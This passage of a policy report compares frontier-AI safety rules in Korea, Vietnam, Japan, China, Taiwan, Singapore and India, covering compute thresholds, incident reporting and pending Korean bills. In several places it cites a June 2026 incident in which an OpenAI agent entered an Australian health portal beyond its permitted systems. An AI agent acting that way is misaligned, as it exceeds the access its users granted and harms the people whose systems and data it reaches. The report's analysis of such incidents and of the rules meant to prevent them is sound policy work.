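The argument for settling some terms above the level of a notice is better. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the Electronic Times that the criteria for high-impact AI should be in the Act or a decree, because companies need to be able to predict whether the law covers them. The same reasoning applies to "substantial modification", which can make a company subject to all the Article 32 duties.

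The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026. 조 reported in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의* that the Federation of Korean Industries sent MSIT 19 requests in October, one group of which asked for more specific rules on high-performance and high-impact AI. This suggests that companies still lacked settled rules, though MSIT may already have issued the notice by then. Without any announcement of a final version, the notice is best treated as a draft as of late November 2026.

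### What the legislature has changed and what it has not

The amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 did not change Article 32. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a summary of the accompanying draft Decree, shows that the amendments were mostly about promoting AI. Besides changing public procurement, they let the state help people pay for AI services and let universities and companies set up AI research institutes with government support.

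The next amendment, which has a similar purpose, requires organisations that produce AI training data in government projects to share it through a public platform, with exceptions such as trade secrets and personal data. Newspim reported that the Cabinet approved it on 13 October 2026 and that it takes effect in April 2027.

Proposals to tighten the safety rules have moved more slowly. 안 reported on 7 August that members of the National Assembly had introduced nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Two were then open for public comment and seven were with the committee for science and ICT. Two of the nine matter most for frontier AI.

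Kim Seong-won's bill of 3 August would let the state designate and manage high-risk models. According to the published summary, designation would depend on a model's danger rather than its compute, so the state could presumably reach a specialised model far below 10^26 operations, which Article 32 cannot. The summary does not define "managing", which could mean anything from requiring regular reports to restricting who may use the model, so the bill could turn out milder or much stricter than the EU's rules.

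Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party and eleven colleagues introduced a bill on AI agents on 25 June. It would require companies to decide in advance what an agent may do, and to manage the risks of security failures and malfunctions when it connects to outside systems. In the case of the Australian health portal, OpenAI would have had to set limits on which systems its agent could enter. A written limit would have stopped the agent only if software enforced it, but it would have given investigators a clear rule to compare with the agent's conduct. Kim Myung-joo of the AI Safety Institute supports such limits and also wants a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money.

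Neither bill appears to have reached a vote by late November, and both are competing with many other AI proposals. Members proposed 477 new AI laws and amendments between the opening of the current Assembly in 2024 and 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the entire previous four-year term, according to 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*.

The National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates policy across ministries, responded on 6 November with a common framework for AI legislation. Under it, the government will consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. This favours both bills in one respect, since both would amend the Act. But the government also wants separate legislation for defence and security, which the Act does not cover, and might prefer to regulate dangerous models through that legislation. The committee also set up a task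 force on superintelligence, which is to identify ten further policy tasks by June 2027.

### Would the changes bring Korea closer to the EU or California?

The proposals would move Korea in different directions.

| Possible change | Compared with the EU | Compared with California |
|---|---|---|
| The state designates dangerous models | Closer, since the Commission can designate models below its threshold | Further away, since SB 53 has no such power |
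| Companies limit what agents may do | Little change; Article 55 has no specific rule of this kind | Little change; SB 53 has none either |
| MSIT lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 | Closer | Further away |
| MSIT finalises the Draft Notice | Closer on binding duties, further away on the 24-hour deadline | Further away, since SB 53 lets developers set most of their own standards |
| MSIT extends the grace period | Further away | Further away |

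Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would achieve little by itself, because Korea's other two conditions would still apply. A government that doubted whether any model posed a broad and serious risk could still decide that none qualified. Letting MSIT designate particular models would change more, because the ministry would not have to wait for a developer to decide that the conditions applied.

The Federation of Korean Industries has asked MSIT to treat AI that a company uses only for its own work differently from commercial services, unless the AI is high-impact. That makes sense for a program that summarises meetings. But without an exception for high-performance AI, the change would confirm that Article 32 does not apply to a frontier model before its developer offers it to others. This would widen the gap with California, where SB 53 covers internal use.

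None of the bills that 안 describes would raise the maximum fine or require developers to publish their Article 32 filings. Korea could therefore adopt the EU's power of designation without the EU's penalties, and it would still lack the public disclosure that California relies on. American states are meanwhile adding their own checks. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of American frontier AI rules. A fine based on turnover would narrow Korea's gap with the EU more than any other single change, because it would make MSIT's orders expensive to ignore.

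## What other Asian governments have adopted

As of late November 2026, Vietnam, Japan, China, Taiwan, Singapore and India do not appear to have any binding safety duty that depends on training compute. Vietnam seems to have come closest to a rule like Korea's Article 32. In October 2025 it was drafting extra duties for powerful general-purpose models, with computing capacity as one possible trigger, but its National Assembly passed the AI law two months later without them.

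On its own, the best-known law in each place gives a poor picture of what companies have to do. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare governments by their whole set of official instruments. They point out that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, while voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute but carry no penalty. Vietnam's law is an example of the first, and Singapore's frameworks of the second.

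### Vietnam: a European draft and a narrower law

Vietnam's science ministry published a draft AI law in late September 2025, about a month after the government had asked for one, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations* (2025). The version of 10 October, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) (Quốc hội is the National Assembly), had a separate part on general-purpose models. Providers of such models would have had to assess risks, publish basic information about what their models could do and give documentation to companies building on them, though open-source models were exempt from these duties unless they posed systemic risk. Article 22 added duties for models with systemic risk. A model would have counted as one if any of these applied:

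- it had high-impact capabilities that significantly affected many systems, sectors or users;
- its scale, computing capacity or range of application exceeded a technical threshold set by the government;
- the National AI Commission, a body chaired by the prime minister, designated it.

The provider would then have had to evaluate the model with standardised tools, test it adversarially, manage systemic risks continuously, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. These duties nearly match those in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. As in the EU, the provider could also have argued that its model posed no systemic risk. It would have had to notify the authorities before the model reached the market. The EU deadline could fall earlier, because the two-week notification period there can end while training is still under way.

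The draft gave no figure for the threshold. It also used the term "computing capacity", which could mean the total computation used in training or the speed of the machines. The government would have had to set the figure and define the term.

These provisions did not last long. On 25 November, Dinh (2025) reported in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* that a new draft cut the obligations for general-purpose models and dropped data-localisation and registration requirements for foreign providers. On 10 December, 429 of the 434 deputies voting approved the law. The proposal for an independent national AI committee had also been dropped, according to the state news agency's report *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VietnamPlus, 2025).

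Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions general-purpose models only among the things the state will build, fund or encourage. The law has no category for systemic risk and no compute threshold.

| | Drafts of autumn 2025 | Law in force since 1 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels for AI systems | Four, the highest of them banned | Three, with a separate list of prohibited acts |
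| General-purpose models | Duties for all providers, with exceptions for open-source models | No separate duties |
| Models with systemic risk | Evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No such category |
| Foreign providers | A local entity or agent for high-risk systems; a representative or contact for medium-risk ones | A contact for high-risk systems; a local presence or representative if certification is compulsory |
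| Fines | A percentage of worldwide revenue for some violations | Amounts left to a government decree |

Vietnam most likely made the cuts to ease the law's demands on foreign companies, since the November draft also relaxed several of their other duties. The government also hopes to develop its own general-purpose models and may not have wanted to regulate them before they existed. Neither reason rules out returning to the idea later, but the government would probably need the National Assembly to act, because the law classifies AI systems and provides no obvious basis for a decree on powerful models.

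#### What Vietnam regulates instead

Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk. A system is high-risk if it could cause significant harm to people's lives, health or rights, or to public interests or national security. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, before anyone puts them into service. For some, an outside body must do the assessment.

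The Vietnamese prime minister's list of high-risk AI systems took effect on 15 August 2026 (Ministry of Science and Technology, *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). It covers education, ethnic and religious affairs, health care, banking, transport and the courts (Nguyen, *List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems promulgated*, 2026). *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (Viet Nam News, 2026) counts 46 systems, most of them related to transport.

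An American company might offer Vietnamese users a general chatbot built on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The chatbot would probably be medium-risk, the level for systems that could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. Before launch, the company would have to write a short dossier on the system's purpose, users, main input data and risk controls, and notify the ministry of its classification. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) says that companies generally need not disclose source code, parameters or raw training data. The company would not have to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon. A much smaller model used to control traffic could face far heavier duties.

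Vietnam also has looser local representation rules than Korea for a foreign company that provides a medium-risk chatbot. *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, October 2025) described a draft that required every foreign AI provider to have legal representation. Under the final law, foreign companies need a contact point only for high-risk systems, so the chatbot provider needs neither a contact point nor a legal representative, however many users it has.

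#### A wider duty to report

Vietnam's incident rules are more relevant to frontier models because they apply at every risk level. Article 12 requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Serious incidents include any event in a system's operation that merely "poses a risk" of significant harm, for instance to life, property or cybersecurity. Under Korea's Draft Notice, an event counts only if the risk has become a reality.

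Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, sets out the details. Tilleke & Gibbins says that providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system in their work) must send a first report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for others. A follow-up is due within 15 days. The firm's list of covered incidents includes only actual harms, such as deaths, damage and disruption, so the authorities may apply the decree more narrowly than the statute's wording allows.

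If the health portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June 2026 had been Vietnamese, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the event posed no risk to cybersecurity. Assuming Vietnam's two reporting deadlines ran from discovery, OpenAI's disclosure on 10 September would have missed both, even if it had discovered the breach as late as 31 August. Vietnam would then have had a clearer case than Korea, where the Draft Notice might not cover a breach that exposed no personal data. Vietnam could still have found the deadlines difficult to enforce, because as of June the national portal where companies are supposed to report had not opened and there was no formal alternative.

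The law allows administrative sanctions, criminal prosecution and claims for compensation. Baker McKenzie noted in 2025 that fines would be unenforceable until the government issued a decree on them. If a high-risk system harms someone even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and may then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. Korea's Article 32 gives victims no such claim.

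Providers and deployers of systems that were operating before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The authorities can suspend a seriously dangerous system before these deadlines.

### Japan: a law that relies on cooperation

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September that year. Most of the Act sets out duties for the government, such as drawing up a national AI plan, building computing facilities and issuing guidelines in line with international norms. Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 requires the government to look into cases where improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and to offer guidance and advice.

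The Act sets no penalty for a company that declines to cooperate. As of August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, it relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. It does not require the developer of a very large model to test it for dangerous capabilities, report an incident by a deadline or appoint a representative. Other Japanese laws that apply to AI, such as those on privacy and copyright, do carry penalties.

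In December 2025 Japan's government adopted its first AI Basic Plan and guidelines on the responsible development and use of AI, neither of which creates fines. In January 2026 it asked X to improve the safeguards on Grok after users had produced sexualised images of real people. The government could publicise the problem and repeat its request, but it could not fine X under the AI Promotion Act.

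How much this matters depends on the company. When the Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that businesses take ministry guidance as an order, the expert was describing firms that deal with the same officials year after year. A Japanese bank or electronics maker has many reasons to stay on good terms with those officials. A San Francisco developer with a sales office in Tokyo has fewer, although the Japanese market is large enough that the developer would not want a public quarrel.

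Japan's contribution to frontier safety has mainly been international. During its G7 presidency in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, these organisations should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including the risk that it helps people develop chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and should share information about incidents. Article 32 and the European rules cover largely the same subjects. The code is voluntary, and companies that follow it can publish progress reports through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

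Japan has no compute threshold, and a Korean-style one would have applied mostly to foreign companies. ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer that opened in January 2025, has 6,128 advanced Nvidia chips and a stated peak of 6.22 × 10^18 operations per second. Running at 40 per cent of that speed on a single model, it would need about 465 days to reach 10^26 operations. This estimate leaves out private and rented capacity.

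Korea legislated even though it is in the same position as Japan. Neither country has a developer known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and both depend on American models and want their industries to catch up. They chose differently because they disagree about what an AI law is for. Japan's government prefers to wait for evidence of harm and rely on existing laws, whereas Korea's decided to have a duty ready before the models arrived.

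### China: registration, content and direct supervision

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to that public. A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers the well-known chatbots, whose providers must register before launch.

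The content duties are extensive. For example, a service must not generate material that incites people to overthrow the state. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (with further training if necessary), and report it. During an inspection, the provider must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, describes what a security assessment involves. The provider must test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank must contain at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

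These pass marks are more exact than anything in Korea's guidelines, which set no failure rate at which a developer must hold back a release. But they measure something else, since the questions deal largely with political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A model could pass by refusing the right questions and still have knowledge that would help a skilled biologist, and anyone able to remove its safeguards could use that knowledge.

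Chinese authorities discuss the dangers of advanced AI in guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version warns that people could lose control of advanced AI and that models could spread knowledge useful for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It suggests grading risks by a system's level of intelligence and the setting and scale of its use.

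China does not appear to have adopted a binding rule aimed specifically at catastrophic risk as of late November 2026. The closest change that year is an amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, which commits the state to strengthening its monitoring and assessment of AI risks and its supervision of AI safety. The amendment gives officials a basis for later rules but does not specify which capabilities developers must test.

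China's general cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within one hour and most other network operators to report them within four. The rules would probably apply if hackers took down an AI developer's service, and the deadline would be shorter than Korea's proposed 24 hours. They fit less well if the developer discovered that its model had given someone a recipe for a toxin.

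#### Why China does not use a compute threshold

California also hosts frontier developers and uses a threshold, so hosting them cannot fully explain why China does not. One difference is that China already had a system for supervising what online services show the public. It required companies to file recommendation algorithms in 2022 and later extended the system to generative AI. Chinese officials also have many ways to put pressure on companies based in the country, so they need a statutory trigger or a named representative less than Korea does when the developer is abroad.

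Compute may also be a poor guide to Chinese models. Prabhakar and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report that it used 2.788 million hours on H800 chips to train V3, which it released in December 2024. An H800 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the total is

2.788 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was 4 per cent of the Korean threshold and less than half of the European one. Yet V3 was the basis for R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. American export controls had limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, which gave them a strong reason to use computing power more efficiently. By mid-2026, according to assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite, the leading Chinese systems were about three to eight months behind the best closed American models.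 Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba had joined DeepSeek near the frontier.

This argument has weakened as Chinese developers have grown. Schwab and colleagues treat China as having a developer above 10^26, so a threshold at that level would now apply to at least one company there. The Chinese government may simply not want to put a special burden on the largest training runs, because it would fall on the companies that it most wants to catch up with the United States.

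Regulating public services leaves two gaps that a rule for models could close. A developer can train and use a powerful model internally without having to register it. Chinese companies also often publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and registering a chatbot in China does little to protect people who run the downloaded model in another country, such as Korea. Article 32 could help if the developer provided the model in Korea and all three Korean conditions were met, though MSIT would have to enforce it against a company in China.

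### Taiwan, Singapore and India

Taiwan's legislature passed an Artificial Intelligence Basic Act in December 2025, and the president promulgated it in January 2026. A "basic act" in this region is often a statement of principles that later laws fill in, and Taiwan's is closer to that model than Korea's. It mostly instructs the government. The digital ministry is to develop a system for classifying AI risks that fits international practice, and other ministries are to write rules for their own sectors. The Act does not set a compute threshold or a reporting deadline, require developers to have a local representative, or impose fines on companies. Ministries could still write strict rules, but the Act directs them towards uses of AI such as medicine and finance.

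Singapore has written some of the region's most practical AI guidance, almost all of it voluntary. Its 2024 framework for generative AI covers testing, incident reporting and security. In January 2026 it issued another for AI agents, which recommends that companies limit in advance what an agent can access and keep named people accountable for what it does. Kim Hyun's bill in Korea would make a similar idea a legal duty. Singapore does have binding laws against some specific harms, including a ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections. For developers of powerful models, it relies on voluntary testing tools and public money, including S$1 billion for AI over five years. A company that ignores the frameworks breaks no AI law, but banks and government agencies in Singapore may prefer suppliers that follow them.

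India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, advised against a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and propose a national database of AI incidents. India's binding additions are amended rules for online platforms, which since February 2026 have required labels on realistic synthetic images, sound and video. A platform that does not comply can lose its legal protection against liability for what its users post. This is a serious threat for a large platform, but it does not depend on how much compute went into the model or whether the model could assist a cyberattack. India has no compute threshold and no general duty on developers to assess severe risks before release.

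### The answers side by side

The table shows the position in late November 2026. "None" and "no" refer only to the main AI instruments; privacy, criminal and consumer laws may impose other duties.

| | Main instrument and its force | Models or uses? | Compute or capability threshold | Must developers assess severe risks? | Must they report AI incidents? | Local representative | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
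| Korea | AI Basic Act, binding since 22 January 2026 | Both | 10^26 operations, plus two further conditions | Yes, under Article 32 | 24 hours, in the Draft Notice | Large foreign operators | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025; companies must cooperate | AI in general | None | No | No | No | None |
| China | Interim Measures, binding since 15 August 2023 | Public services and their content | None | Security assessment, mainly of content | Illegal content; other incidents under cybersecurity rules | No separate duty | Orders, suspension and penalties under other laws |
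| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026; mainly instructs the government | Mainly uses, through later rules | None | No | No | No | None |
| Vietnam | AI law, binding since 1 March 2026 | Uses | None | Only as part of the duties for high-risk systems | 72 hours or five working days | Only for high-risk systems | Administrative or criminal; fines left to a decree |
| Singapore | Model frameworks of 2024 and 2026, voluntary | Both | None | Recommended | Recommended | No | None |
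| India | Guidelines of November 2025, voluntary; labelling rules binding since February 2026 | Mainly uses and content | None | No | Voluntary | None specific to AI developers | Platforms can lose liability protection |

South Korea is the only country in the table with a threshold. It stands out less clearly on incident reporting, because Vietnam's duty was in force while Korea's 24-hour rule was still a draft. A developer with a chatbot in both countries could therefore have had a firmer deadline in Vietnam than in Korea.

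The table shows little about how much pressure officials apply in practice. A Chinese developer would probably respond faster to a phone call from its regulator than an American developer would to a written order from MSIT, but only the order would appear in a comparison of statutes.

### Three kinds of similarity

Commentators who say that an Asian country is following Western AI rules may mean its rules on how AI is used, its rules on powerful models or its diplomacy. Evidence that it follows the West in one of these areas is often weak evidence that it does so in the others.

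Rules that sort AI uses by risk have spread the furthest. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says that Vietnam took many of its concepts from the EU AI Act. Both laws include conformity assessments, human oversight duties and separate roles for providers and deployers. Korea's high-impact category works in a similar way, and Taiwan is planning its own classification. But a country can adopt all of these rules without setting any requirements for the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models, as Vietnam has done.

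Duties triggered by compute are much rarer, though Korea has them and Vietnam considered them. The Vietnamese draft followed the EU's rules more closely than Korea's. It used the European term "systemic risk", allowed officials to designate a model, let the provider contest the model's status and withdrew the open-source exception from the riskiest models. Korea's Article 32 has none of these features. Any one of the Vietnamese draft's three triggers would have been enough, while Korea requires all three of its conditions. Like the Korean Act, the draft left the threshold to the government, but legislators often leave technical figures to a decree, so this is weak evidence of borrowing.

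The third kind is taking part in international commitments, which requires no change in domestic law. China, India, Japan, Korea and Singapore all signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023, then each regulated developers differently. The Seoul commitments also included companies from countries with very different laws. Signing shows that a government or company accepts that a risk deserves attention, and it may lead to shared testing methods, but it does not set specific duties, deadlines or penalties for developers in that country.

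Fewer Asian governments have joined formal treaties. Schwab and colleagues note that the non-member states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention included none from South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Japan did take part and has signed the convention. It has gone further than Korea or China in this respect even though its domestic duties are the lightest of the three, so a country's diplomacy is not a reliable guide to its laws.

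Confusing these similarities can make convergence look stronger than it is. Vietnam's AI law resembles the EU's in its rules for hospitals and banks, but it does not regulate models with systemic risk. The legislature abandoned a draft that would have done so.

### Has anyone followed Article 32?

None of the six governments appears to have put an equivalent of Article 32 into force or to cite it as a model. The closest link is a VietnamPlus report that Vietnam's safeguards for high-risk systems draw on the EU and Korea, and that its measures to promote AI resemble Japan's. That gives Korea some influence in the region, but through its rules on high-impact AI. The report does not mention Article 32, and the comparable part of Vietnam's draft had already been removed.

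It is too early to conclude that other governments have rejected the Korean approach. In August 2026, Article 32 offered governments such as Taiwan's or Vietnam's a compute threshold and a short list of tasks to copy. Korea had no final rules on testing or incidents, and there was no example of a developer that had complied. The EU's system is easier to borrow from, even for a government that likes Korea's higher threshold, because it has a longer Act, a detailed Code and a regulator with staff.

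In November 2026, the Australian government announced plans for a frontier AI law that would require independent evaluations and incident reports and create a dedicated regulator, 김 reported. The duties would apply to frontier companies that want to do business in Australia. The government argued that safety duties would help it detect agents acting outside their instructions and respond sooner.

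Like Korea, Australia wants to regulate developers that are mostly based abroad. Its plan is more demanding in one respect because it would require an outside evaluator, which Korea's Article 32 does not. But the Australian government has not decided which models the law would cover or when it would start, so it is unclear whether the law will use a compute threshold, let alone the same one as Korea.
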